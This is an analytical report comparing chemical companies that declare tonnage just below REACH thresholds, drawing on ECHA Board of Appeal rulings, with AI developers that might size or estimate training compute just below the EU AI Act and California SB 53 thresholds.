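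REACH thresholds are also round numbers, and companies often order and estimate in round numbers. An order of exactly 100 tonnes puts a company in the higher band, so rounding could hide an excess just below the threshold, or produce a false one if companies round down to 99. Comparing the pattern at 100 tonnes with those at 50, 200 and 500, where the information requirements don't change, would help distinguish rounding from avoidance.

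Even clear bunching would not prove that anyone had lied. A company can correctly declare 95 tonnes because it turned away orders, delayed a delivery until January or shared imports with an affiliate. To find false reporting, an authority would have to compare declared volumes with production records, invoices and customs data. If the volumes in those records also bunched below 100 tonnes, companies would really be limiting their volumes, but if only the declared volumes did, some companies would be reporting less than they handled.

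## Judging a downgrade made after ECHA has asked for studies

Inspectors have not recorded why companies end up in the wrong band, but some companies have had to explain a change of band in a legal dispute. In each case, the company moved its registration to a lower band while ECHA was preparing a request for studies, and ECHA requested the studies anyway. At least seven such cases reached ECHA's Board of Appeal between 2020 and 2024. None appears to have ended in a finding that the company had abused the procedure.

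The Board of Appeal is part of ECHA but decides independently, and companies can challenge its rulings in the EU's General Court, according to the Board's *Summary of the Decision of 13 August 2024* (2024).

A downgrade is not an under-declaration if the company's volume really is below the threshold. The first question is therefore whether the lower band matches the volume that the law counts. The second is whether the company may use that band to escape a request that ECHA has already drafted. The appeals have mostly been about the second question.

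### Two BASF companies and a zinc pigment

BASF Colors & Effects and BASF SE were the only registrants of a zinc pigment, each at 100 to 1,000 tonnes. According to the *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2021) in joined cases A-006-2020 and A-007-2020, ECHA opened a compliance check of both dossiers in March 2019 and sent draft decisions on 27 June. Twelve days later, both companies lowered their registered tonnage to 10 to 100 tonnes. ECHA accepted the updates as complete the next day, but a completeness check does not test the tonnage.

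In August the companies told ECHA that they had chosen the higher band because of a positive business forecast. They said that production had stayed far below 1,000 tonnes, that they did not expect it to rise, and that they planned to stop making the pigment in 2020. This does not show whether production was below 100 tonnes, the threshold that mattered. The Board's decision contains no yearly volumes for either company.

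ECHA's policy was to ignore downgrades made after it had asked for studies. *European Chemicals Agency to consider tonnage downgrades after the draft decision*, by the law firm Steptoe, quotes a 2019 press release in which ECHA said that registrants could not downgrade retrospectively to remove its requests. On 1 April 2020, ECHA adopted a final decision that included four Annex IX requests: a genotoxicity study in live rodents, long-term toxicity studies on fish and on aquatic invertebrates, and the identification of degradation products.

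On appeal, ECHA argued that REACH prevented it from considering the downgrades. Under Article 50, a company that stops making or importing a substance need not provide further information, and ECHA read this as excluding any smaller fall in volume. The Board disagreed because Article 50 deals with complete stops, which change the status of the registration. An ordinary downgrade needs no special rule, since the information required under Article 12 already depends on the tonnage band. ECHA had also told the Board that it did consider downgrades made between the start of a check and the draft decision, so its cut-off date was its own administrative choice.

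The Board accepted that ECHA may set a cut-off for efficiency, but held that ECHA must still consider "substantial new information" that arrives later. A downgrade is substantial because it can remove a whole annex from the request. It is new if the company reports it after the cut-off, even if it could have done so earlier. ECHA had complained that the two companies updated too late. The Board said this might be true but was irrelevant to the appeal.

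ECHA also argued that it had to refuse every late downgrade because registrants would otherwise use them to escape their responsibilities. The Board held that ECHA cannot presume this and must assess each downgrade individually. ECHA may disregard a downgrade as an abuse of procedure if the draft decision was the main trigger and the company had no objective industrial or commercial reasons for it. To assess this, ECHA may look at evidence such as the company's yearly volumes since registration.

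PETA International Science Consortium and Cruelty Free Europe intervened on the companies' side. They argued that ECHA had to take the downgrades into account and should then have dropped all the Annex IX requests. The companies had invoked the rule that tests on vertebrate animals are a last resort, and the Board agreed that ECHA had broken it by risking unnecessary studies. That argument depends on the downgrade being genuine, because the law requires the studies if a company still handles more than 100 tonnes.

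In November 2021 the Board annulled the Annex IX requests and sent the cases back to ECHA without deciding whether the downgrades were justified. If they were, the two companies could together make almost 200 tonnes a year, and nobody would have to provide the Annex IX studies.

### ECHA's test of the preceding year

The French company Arkema appealed less than four weeks after the zinc ruling and cited that ruling. Arkema had moved heptan-1-ol from the top tonnage band to the 100 to 1,000 tonne band after receiving a draft decision. ECHA revoked the contested Annex X requests, and the Board closed the case in January 2022, according to the ECHA Board of Appeal's *Announcement of appeal* (2022).

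The ECHA Board of Appeal's *Decision of the Chairman of the Board of Appeal* (2022) describes another case, in which the German company Schott had moved its strontium fluoride registration from the 10–100 tonne band to the 1–10 tonne band. ECHA's executive director admitted that the agency had failed to consider the change and withdrew the whole decision. ECHA was correcting its own procedure in both cases, so neither outcome is evidence of whether the company's volume had really fallen.

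In July 2022, ECHA announced that it might now consider changes of band until it had sent the registrant the final decision. A company that downgraded after the draft decision had to tell ECHA, update its dossier and prove how much of the substance it had made or imported in the preceding calendar year. ECHA accepted the downgrade if that volume was in the lower band, whatever the company's reasons, and ignored it if the volume was in the higher band. ECHA later defended disregarding companies' reasons by saying that companies can present many kinds of reason as industrial or commercial.

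A test based on one year is quick and hard to dispute, but it can accept an unjustified downgrade or reject a justified one. The table shows three invented companies that each receive a draft decision in year 5 and downgrade from the 100 to 1,000 tonne band that spring.

| Company | Tonnes in years 1 to 4 | Tonnes in years 5 and 6 | Result of the one-year test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 180, 150, 125, 104 | 85, 80 | ECHA ignores the downgrade |
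| Forecast never met | 70, 75, 68, 72 | 74, 71 | ECHA accepts it |
| One bad year | 160, 155, 158, 97 | 150, 155 | ECHA accepts it |

A company whose volume is declining has to provide studies that its current volume does not require. A company with one bad year escapes the request, even though its sales recover within months. It must return to the higher tonnage band when it reaches 100 tonnes, but by then ECHA may have adopted the decision without including it.

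### A customer that wanted less

BASF SE challenged the one-year test in a case much like the steady decline in the table. It had registered 1,6-dichlorohexane at 100 to 1,000 tonnes in 2013. ECHA sent BASF a draft decision in January 2022, and BASF did not comment, according to the ECHA Board of Appeal's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2024) in case A-001-2023. Four months later, BASF lowered its registration to 10 to 100 tonnes.

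ECHA asked for the 2021 volume, which was above 100 tonnes. BASF explained that a single outside customer had always taken more than 100 tonnes a year but had announced, after recent negotiations, that its future demand would no longer exceed that amount. ECHA disregarded the downgrade because of the 2021 figure. In November 2022 it adopted a final decision that listed BASF and one other registrant as required to provide Annex IX information.

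BASF first argued that ECHA had settled the matter in May 2022 by accepting the updated dossier as complete. The Board rejected this argument because a completeness check does not cover the quality of what a company submits, so ECHA could examine the downgrade afterwards.

BASF also argued that the other registrant would have to supply the studies anyway, so removing BASF from the list would not harm health or the environment. ECHA replied that a downgrade can affect how registrants share data and costs. If one of two companies sharing the studies drops out, the other has to pay for all of them. The Board decided the case without ruling on this point.

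BASF won on its remaining argument, that ECHA had not assessed the case individually. ECHA had looked only at 2021, although ten months of 2022 had passed when it adopted the decision. It had not examined the customer's reduced demand or mentioned BASF's explanation to the member states that reviewed the draft. ECHA relied on Regulation 2019/1692, under which companies calculate quantities by calendar year. The Board answered that the regulation concerns that calculation, not which years matter in judging a downgrade.

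The Board also ruled that ECHA, not the company, bears the burden of proof when it alleges an abuse of procedure. ECHA could not have proved an abuse from a single year's volume. In August 2024 the Board annulled the part of the decision that required Annex IX information from BASF, and sent the case back.

The Board did not decide whether BASF's explanation was correct. It obtained documents from BASF during the appeal but did not discuss them in its reasoning. The explanation also does not establish BASF's total volume, because BASF had described this customer's purchases as only part of it. If the customer now took 95 tonnes and other uses accounted for 10, BASF would still belong in the higher band. ECHA could have asked for BASF's total orders and production plans for 2022.

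### Two further appeals

LANXESS received a draft decision on 1,2-dichlorobenzene in June 2023. It replied that its production had been falling continuously, and in July it moved its registration from the top tonnage band to the band for 100 to 1,000 tonnes. In October, ECHA still requested an extended reproductive toxicity study under Annex X, because the available information showed a volume above 1,000 tonnes in the preceding year. In December, LANXESS updated the dossier again, moving its 2022 volume to the lower band as well. These dates come from the ECHA Board of Appeal's *Announcement of appeal* (2024) for case A-001-2024.

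The company's December update may have corrected an outdated dossier entry that ECHA had relied on, or the company may have changed the 2022 entry to help its appeal. Production records for 2022 would show which entry was right.

Cefic reports that the Board ruled against ECHA's approach here as well. ECHA must judge the dossier as it stands on the day it adopts the decision, and must take a downgrade into account unless it can show an abuse of procedure. People's past exposure to larger volumes does not entitle ECHA to demand the studies required for a higher band.

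The remaining appeal began with a testing proposal rather than a compliance check. In December 2022, 20 days after a draft decision, BASF downgraded 2,4,4-trimethylpentene from the 100 to 1,000 tonne band to the one below. ECHA adopted the final decision in May 2024 and still listed BASF at the Annex IX level. After BASF appealed in July, ECHA's executive director removed it from the list. The Board of Appeal closed the case in September, according to its *Announcement of appeal* (2024) for case A-004-2024.

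BASF companies brought four of the seven appeals, but this is weak evidence about their conduct because a large manufacturer receives more draft decisions than a small one. Companies whose downgrades ECHA accepted had no reason to appeal, so the published cases also leave out whatever ECHA found convincing.

### Stopping before or after the final decision

A company can also respond to a draft decision by giving up the substance altogether. Cefic explains in its guide that the consequences depend on when the company stops.

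| When the company stops | Studies it owes | Registration | If it wants to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any draft decision | No new requests | Inactive | It reactivates the registration free of charge |
| After the draft, before the final decision | None of those in the draft | Invalid | It registers again and pays a new fee |
| After the final decision | All those in the decision | Inactive | It reactivates the registration free of charge |

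Authorities can still ask for more in a substance evaluation if they suspect a long-term risk to health or the environment.

A case involving the Italian company Polynt tested the rule in the last row. In December 2017, ECHA adopted a compliance decision on a Polynt-made substance that keeps car cables flexible. The decision required a 90-day toxicity study by 3 January 2019. Two weeks before the deadline, a supplier told Polynt that a fire had ended its production of an ingredient. On the due date, Polynt submitted an argument for using data on similar substances instead of the study. ECHA found the argument insufficient, and in May 2019 Polynt reported that it had stopped making the substance.

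Polynt argued that it did not have to provide anything more, and that no other supplier had an equivalent ingredient. The Board of Appeal dismissed its appeal, A-009-2020, the same day it ruled on the zinc pigment. ECHA had listed both disputes among the Board's most important pending cases.

In *Polynt v ECHA* (2024), the EU General Court agreed with the Board about Article 50. ECHA cannot make new requests to a company that has stopped producing, but the company must still provide the information required by any decision ECHA adopted earlier. Otherwise, a company could ignore a decision, continue producing and then avoid providing the information by stopping, which would be unfair to registrants that had complied. The Court added that a substance can remain in circulation after production ends, as this one did in car cables.

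ECHA treats downgrades the same way. Once ECHA has sent a company the final decision, the company must supply everything it requires, even if the company's volume falls afterwards. Before that point, a downgrade is much more attractive than a complete stop, because the company keeps a valid registration, pays no fee for moving down, and can go on selling up to the threshold.

### Why past years go unpunished

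In the zinc pigment case, the ECHA Board of Appeal explained that ECHA uses a compliance check to find the gaps in a dossier at the time of its decision and to have the company fill them. ECHA does not use the check to determine when the company was in breach or whether it updated its tonnage band late.

As a result, a company can sell a substance for years at a volume that requires Annex IX information without providing all of it. If the company then reduces its volume for good reasons before ECHA adopts the final decision, it never has to fill the gaps. National authorities can still penalise the earlier breach, but a fine would not produce the studies.

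The General Court does not appear to have ruled on a tonnage downgrade. Its remark about car cables explained why a company must obey a decision that already existed. The remark still seems to support ECHA's view that past volumes matter, since a chemical sold at 150 tonnes a year does not disappear when sales fall to 90.

### A real cut that the draft decision caused

The Board's test is hardest to apply when a company actually reduces its volume because of the draft decision. For example, a company that sells 110 tonnes a year at a profit of EUR 1,000 per tonne would lose EUR 11,000 a year by cutting sales to 99 tonnes. If the Annex IX studies cost EUR 400,000, as assumed here, the lost profit would take about 36 years to equal the cost of the studies.

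The company's new band is correct, and the company has a sound financial reason for the cut. But the draft decision prompted the cut, and the Board describes a downgrade prompted mainly by a draft decision as an abuse. Article 50 expressly allows a registrant to stop production on receiving a draft decision, so withdrawing from the market in response to ECHA is not improper in itself. However, a registrant that stops production loses its registration, while this company keeps one. The Board has also said that a complete stop is fundamentally different from other changes of band.

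No published ruling appears to settle the question. Because ECHA has to prove abuse, a company that really stays at 99 tonnes would probably win. A company that plans to return to 110 tonnes once ECHA has closed the file is in a much weaker position.

### Assessing a downgrade step by step

The dates are the easiest evidence to obtain. They are available for four of the substances.

| Substance | From draft decision to downgrade | From downgrade to final decision |
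|---|---|---|
| Zinc pigment | 12 days | About 9 months |
| 1,6-dichlorohexane | 125 days | About 5.5 months |
| 1,2-dichlorobenzene | 36 days | About 2.5 months |
| 2,4,4-trimethylpentene | 20 days | About 17 months |

A quick downgrade may be only weak evidence of evasion, because an honest company may react just as fast. It may have left an outdated band alone for years, until a draft decision made the band expensive to keep. It then has 30 days to comment. Suppose that 60% of companies with outdated bands downgrade within that time, and 90% of companies trying to evade the studies do. If one downgrade in ten is evasive, a quick response raises the probability of evasion from 10% to about 14%.

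Advisers also encourage companies to consider downgrading at this point. Steptoe suggests that a company with a draft decision consider whether it can respond with a downgrade, and document its objective reasons. Cefic tells companies to watch the evaluation status that ECHA publishes for each substance, and treats an evaluation as a cue to downgrade if the company handled less than its registered band in the past year. A company that follows Cefic's advice is therefore correcting an outdated band.

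A company that watches the status closely can downgrade before the draft arrives. ECHA's 2022 announcement requires proof of volume only from companies that downgrade after the draft arrives. An early downgrade is therefore not much better evidence of good faith than a late one, and an assessor should look at the volumes in both cases.

The assessor should get countable volumes for at least three or four calendar years, plus monthly figures for the current one. If the current year's total has already reached the threshold, the lower band is wrong, and the assessor doesn't need to prove an abuse of procedure. If it hasn't, the earlier years' figures help distinguish a long decline from a sudden drop. In the zinc pigment case, those figures would have shown whether production had ever come near the forecast.

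Where the missing tonnes went also matters. If an affiliate began importing the same substance in the month of the downgrade, the group may have moved the volume instead of losing it. The affiliate's imports may be lawful, but in that case the registrant could not truthfully attribute the downgrade to a fall in demand.

Contracts and forecasts can show why the volume fell. Cefic advises companies to keep customer orders and production plans for this purpose. Documents that predate the draft decision are the most convincing, because nobody wrote them with ECHA's request in mind. If the company blames a customer, the assessor needs that customer's own notice and the other customers' orders. The original forecast and later sales budgets should show when managers stopped believing a forecast that the company now calls optimistic. An email proposing to hold sales at 99 tonnes until ECHA had adopted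 its decision would be strong evidence of abuse.

The next step is to check who remains in the higher band. This shows how the downgrade affects other people, but reveals little about why the company made it. Another registrant still owed the Annex IX studies for dichlorohexane. For the zinc pigment, nobody would have owed them, so those requests would have lapsed.

Volumes after the final decision are often the best evidence about a downgrade, but ECHA cannot have them when it decides. For trimethylpentene, it could have asked for volumes for the whole of 2023 before adopting its decision. In quicker cases, it could ask for the next two years' figures afterwards, under its general power to request information from registrants. A company that returns to 150 tonnes soon after escaping the request for studies may simply have found a new customer, and the date of the new contract would help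 to show this. The duties of the higher band apply to it again whatever the reason. If it stays registered at 10 to 100 tonnes, a national inspector can use its production records to prove an ordinary under-declaration.

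## Training an AI model just below a compute threshold

Some AI laws set thresholds in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, much as REACH sets them in tonnes. There appears to be no published evidence that any developer has sized a training run to stay below one. Doing so would generally be lawful, though, and would require little change from a developer whose plans are already close to the threshold.

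### The thresholds in December 2026

Two thresholds are in force, one in the EU and one in California. New York has adopted California's figure in a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, guard against cyberattack |
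| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident |

The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large. FLOP stands for floating-point operations.

The EU figure applies to general-purpose models, which can handle a wide range of tasks. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25, although the EU had amended other parts of the Act. The law presumes that a model above that figure has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict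 access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

In California, 10^26 is part of the definition of a "frontier model", so a model trained with less compute is outside the law altogether. The law has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only developers with annual revenue above USD 500 million have the heavier duties, which include publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill behind that version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the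 general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model the same way California does.

US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also used a threshold of 10^26, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models that use biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How a developer arrives at its number

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

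*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*.

Here *P* is the number of parameters, the values in the model that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^24 operations, 4% below the EU threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would take 1.02 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold.

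The rule of six operations per parameter per training token works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many large models use only some of them. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 4.8 × 10^25 operations, while counting the operations the hardware performs gives 4.8 × 10^24. The second figure is correct under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which measure training compute by the operations performed.

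The guidelines also let a developer estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. If 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips run for 23 days at 50% of peak speed, the result is 9.8 × 10^24 operations. At 52%, it is 1.02 × 10^25. A small error in the average can therefore put the estimate on the wrong side of the 10^25 threshold.

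Pretraining, the long first run on a large body of text, is only part of the total compute, because the Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table adds invented amounts of later work to the 100-billion-parameter example.

| Activity | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 16 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Generating 3 trillion tokens of private training text with a model of the same size | 0.6 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
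| Reinforcement learning that takes a tenth as much compute as pretraining | 0.96 × 10^24 | 1.12 × 10^25 |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Not counted | 1.12 × 10^25 |
| Safety tests | Not counted | 1.12 × 10^25 |

The compute used to generate text counts even if the developer discards most of the text, because the developer had to generate all of it to select the best. Publicly accessible text does not count, whoever generated it. The count also excludes the compute for experiments that only teach the engineers something, and the compute used to train a larger model from which the developer distils a smaller one. Less precise arithmetic makes training cheaper but doesn't lower the count, because every operation counts equally, whatever its precision.

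A developer that counts only pretraining compute would put this model below the threshold, when the true total is 12% above it. A chemical company makes the same kind of mistake if it forgets to include a second plant in its tonnage, and the developer's mistake could just as easily be innocent.

### Estimates, errors and the duty to notify

The Commission accepts any estimation method that, in the developer's best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must document its assumptions. With an estimate of 9.6 × 10^24, the actual figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25. Only an estimate below about 7.7 × 10^24 leaves the whole range under the threshold.

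Read literally, the guidelines might even let a developer whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP report 9.6 × 10^24, because the two figures are less than 30% apart. That would be a weak defence, because the guidelines are not binding and Article 51 refers to the computation used for training, not the developer's estimate of it. REACH has no comparable margin, so a company with 101 tonnes belongs in the band above 100.

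A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*. Since developers plan large runs and reserve the chips in advance, the Commission expects a compute estimate before pretraining begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking its compute as long as it is developing the model.

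Forecasts therefore matter more here than under REACH, where a company may use one to choose its band but doesn't have to. California's law goes further by including intent in its definition of a frontier developer, which covers anyone who has started to train a frontier model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. A training plan for 1.2 × 10^26 operations would help show that the law applied from the first day of training, even if the run was still far below the threshold.

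A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold can also argue that the model is not among the most advanced and so should not count as posing systemic risk. The developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, and the standard for "most advanced" rises as other models improve. A developer at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore use this lawful route instead of training with less compute or hiding the excess, which somewhat weakens the incentive to do either.

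### No documented case of a run sized to the threshold

For a REACH registrant, crossing 100 tonnes costs roughly the price of the missing studies. No comparable price list exists for the duties above 10^25, but there is some sign that developers or their governments consider them heavy. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. This lobbying supports the idea that developers have an incentive to stay below the threshold, but it isn't evidence that anyone trained a smaller model because of it.

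No developer appears to have said publicly that it limited a training run to stay below a compute threshold. Nor does any regulator appear to have found a developer doing so, or passing the EU threshold without notifying the Commission. Regulators have had little time to look. By early December the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before they began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, but about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

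A cluster of models just below 10^25 would be a clue that developers were staying under the threshold, like the excess of registrants below 100 tonnes that ECHA could look for. No test of this kind appears to have been published, and one would be hard to carry out, partly because there are so few models. The Italian study of firms near revenue thresholds had millions of observations, whereas in April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Outsiders also have to estimate how much compute many developers used. If their estimates can be 30% out in either direction, a model trained with 9.6 × 10^24 could easily appear to be above the threshold, and a real gap between models at 9 and 11 × 10^24 could disappear.

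Lawmakers may also have put a threshold where models were already common. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose that figure after estimating the training compute of eight models with about one billion parameters. Five of the estimates fall between 1.0 and 1.8 × 10^23 operations. These models would cluster at the threshold on a chart, but only because the Commission based the threshold on them. A cluster below 10^25 would be more suspicious if it appeared only after the EU chose that threshold.

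Even then, individual developers could have other reasons for stopping there. A company may run out of money, chips or good text, or want a smaller model that is cheaper to run for its customers. If its internal plan fell from 18 to 16 trillion tokens the week after a lawyer's memo about the threshold, while the chips for the longer run were still available, that would prove the motive. But the developer would still have broken no rule if its total really was below 10^25, just like the chemical company that turns away orders at 90 tonnes.

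### The argument over gaming

*The Limits of Thresholds* (July 2024), by the AI developer Cohere, warns that developers might hold training compute below a threshold and use other techniques to raise performance. It suggests they might also keep the volume of biological data low to avoid the stricter limit in the US executive order. The paper names no developer that had done either. Cohere has an interest in the rules because it builds models, but any fixed threshold creates the incentive it describes.

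The news site Transformer defended compute thresholds in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. One objection it answers is that developers could hide how much compute they use by spreading training over many locations. It considers secret training of a frontier model "vanishingly unlikely", because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government, with a good chance of getting caught.

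That is a reasonable answer on concealment, at least for the largest models. It doesn't address Cohere's main concern, because a developer that really uses 9.6 × 10^24 operations is not concealing anything.

The cost argument is also weaker at the EU threshold than at the American one. On H100 chips running at half their peak speed, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours. Assuming a price of USD 2 an hour, that costs about USD 11 million, against USD 112 million for 10^26. These figures leave out staff and failed experiments, but many more companies can afford the smaller run. A company could also under-report its compute without telling an obvious lie, since assuming a slightly low chip speed or leaving out some generated text would look like a mistake. ECHA found that about half the companies it checked had claimed the wrong company size to get a lower fee, so self-declared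 figures can often be wrong without an elaborate scheme.

The research group Epoch AI supported Cohere's concern with evidence in a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, a large AI developer. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that had extra training in reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

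The comparison rests on guesses about OpenAI's models, including whether o1 was built on GPT-4o. o1 also spends more time than GPT-4o on each answer, so training doesn't account for the whole gain. The article has firmer numbers for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the base model.

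These results suggest that a developer may be able to stay below a threshold while losing little capability. In the worked example, it could pretrain on 14.5 trillion tokens instead of 16 trillion and use the compute saved for reinforcement learning. Total training compute would still be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, because the EU counts both, but the model would probably be much better at mathematics and science. Compute used to reason through each answer after release doesn't count towards the training total.

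A developer that had never heard of the AI Act would also shift from pretraining to reasoning training, because reasoning training improves a model more for the same money. The shift is therefore very weak evidence that a developer is trying to stay below the compute threshold. It is stronger evidence that a fixed threshold will miss capable models, whether or not anyone is trying to avoid it.

To address this problem, Transformer proposes using compute only as a first filter and extending the rules to models below the threshold that match the capabilities of those above it. It argues that without a threshold, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which only the largest companies could afford. The EU already considers both compute and capabilities, while California uses compute alone to decide which models its law covers.

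### How far the comparison with tonnage holds

| Question | Tonnage under REACH | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who works out the number? | The registrant | The developer |
| What does a company just below the threshold report? | Its tonnage band | No notification |
| Who holds the records? | The company, with some import data at customs | The developer, and its cloud company if it rents chips |
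| Can the number fall later? | Yes, the count restarts every January | No, it accumulates over the model's life |
| Can regulators reach a company below the line? | Only in limited ways, such as a substance evaluation | Yes in the EU, no in California |

A developer that wrongly puts its training compute at 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold of 10^25, makes no false declaration, because it doesn't notify the Commission. In this respect the threshold is closer to the one-tonne limit for registration than to the 100-tonne limit between bands, since a company that wrongly thinks it handles 0.9 tonnes doesn't send ECHA a dossier either.

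The Commission can still ask how much compute a developer used to train a model below the threshold. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI of the AI Act includes the training compute. They must show it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that carries out this part of the Act. Some open-source models below the threshold are exempt from this requirement, but the Commission also has a general power to demand information from developers.

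California gives outsiders less information for checking whether a model exceeds the threshold. The report that a developer publishes with each new model must include details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but need not include its training compute. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify which models the definitions cover.

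Epoch AI says compute can be audited after training. That seems right where records of chips and running times survive, and a training run's compute may be easier to reconstruct than a year of chemical imports spread over dozens of mixtures. But customs declarations give inspectors outside data on imports, and there is no routine equivalent for compute, so a developer with its own data centre may hold every record an inspector needs.

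The AI rules have no equivalent of a tonnage downgrade. A company can reduce its tonnage from 110 this year to 90 next year, but a developer can't reduce the 1.1 × 10^25 operations it has already used to train a model. The developer can only correct a bad estimate or argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. If it corrected a figure from 1.05 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^24 shortly after the Commission asked about its safety tests, the timing would raise the same suspicion as a tonnage downgrade after a draft decision. Records of chip use could be more conclusive evidence for the correction than sales forecasts are for a chemical downgrade, because the training is already finished.

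Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but Bertuzzi wrote in April that the Commission had not committed to an update. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would free a developer that trained a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the presumption, and would give developers planning to use slightly more than 10^26 a new reason to stay below it.

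The two regimes differ most in what regulators can do below the threshold. ECHA cannot demand Annex IX studies from a company just because its 90 tonnes are unusually harmful, although a substance evaluation may lead to some of the same requests. The Commission, however, can designate a model as posing systemic risk at any level of compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to a model that may qualify. The duties for systemic-risk models apply from the day the developer learns of the designation.

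A model can also fall under the duties without a designation if it has high-impact capabilities. A developer that trains an exceptionally good model with 9.6 × 10^24 operations may therefore have to do the same safety work as one above the threshold. But a developer that trains a model from scratch currently has to notify the Commission only if the model passes the compute threshold, so the Commission might first learn of a model below it from published test results or from a complaint by a company that builds on the model.

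## Derivative models and affiliated developers under compute thresholds

Many AI models are derivative models, made by further training or modifying an existing model. At the end of 2024, the sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's openly available family of models, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). A compute threshold therefore needs a rule for whether the operations used to make the original model count towards the new model's total. If two companies did the work, it also needs a rule for which of them is responsible for that total. Under REACH, a company counts only its own tonnes of a substance, not those of its affiliates, but the AI laws have more complicated rules.

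### Later work by the original developer

The European Commission counts a model from the start of its large pretraining run, and treats everything the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) later does to it as part of the same model. Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 8.5 × 10^24 operations, then updates it twice, using 10^24 operations each time. The second update brings the model's total to 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold of 10^25, even if the provider sold the three versions under different names.

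A new pretraining run starts a new model. But if the developer starts that run from an older model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), it must include the compute that produced those weights in the new model's total. If it merges the weights of several models, it must also add up their compute.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares this final text with the Commission's consultation paper. According to the law firm, the final version makes explicit that later work by the original provider never creates a new model.

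California and New York count an original developer's compute in much the same way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to a preceding model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The New York State Senate copied the bill's wording into the amended RAISE Act.

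### When another company modifies the model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* treats one-third more firmly, as the point above which modifiers become providers.

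If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a base model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

This fallback is stricter than the normal rule. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a base model that took 3 × 10^25. If the company knows the base figure, its modification is 17% of the original and it does not become a provider. If it can't find out the figure, it exceeds the fallback limit and becomes a provider. Outside estimates of the base model's compute may also be too low, because they usually cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, another article by Pistillo and colleagues. An estimate that is too low also lowers the limit for the modifier.

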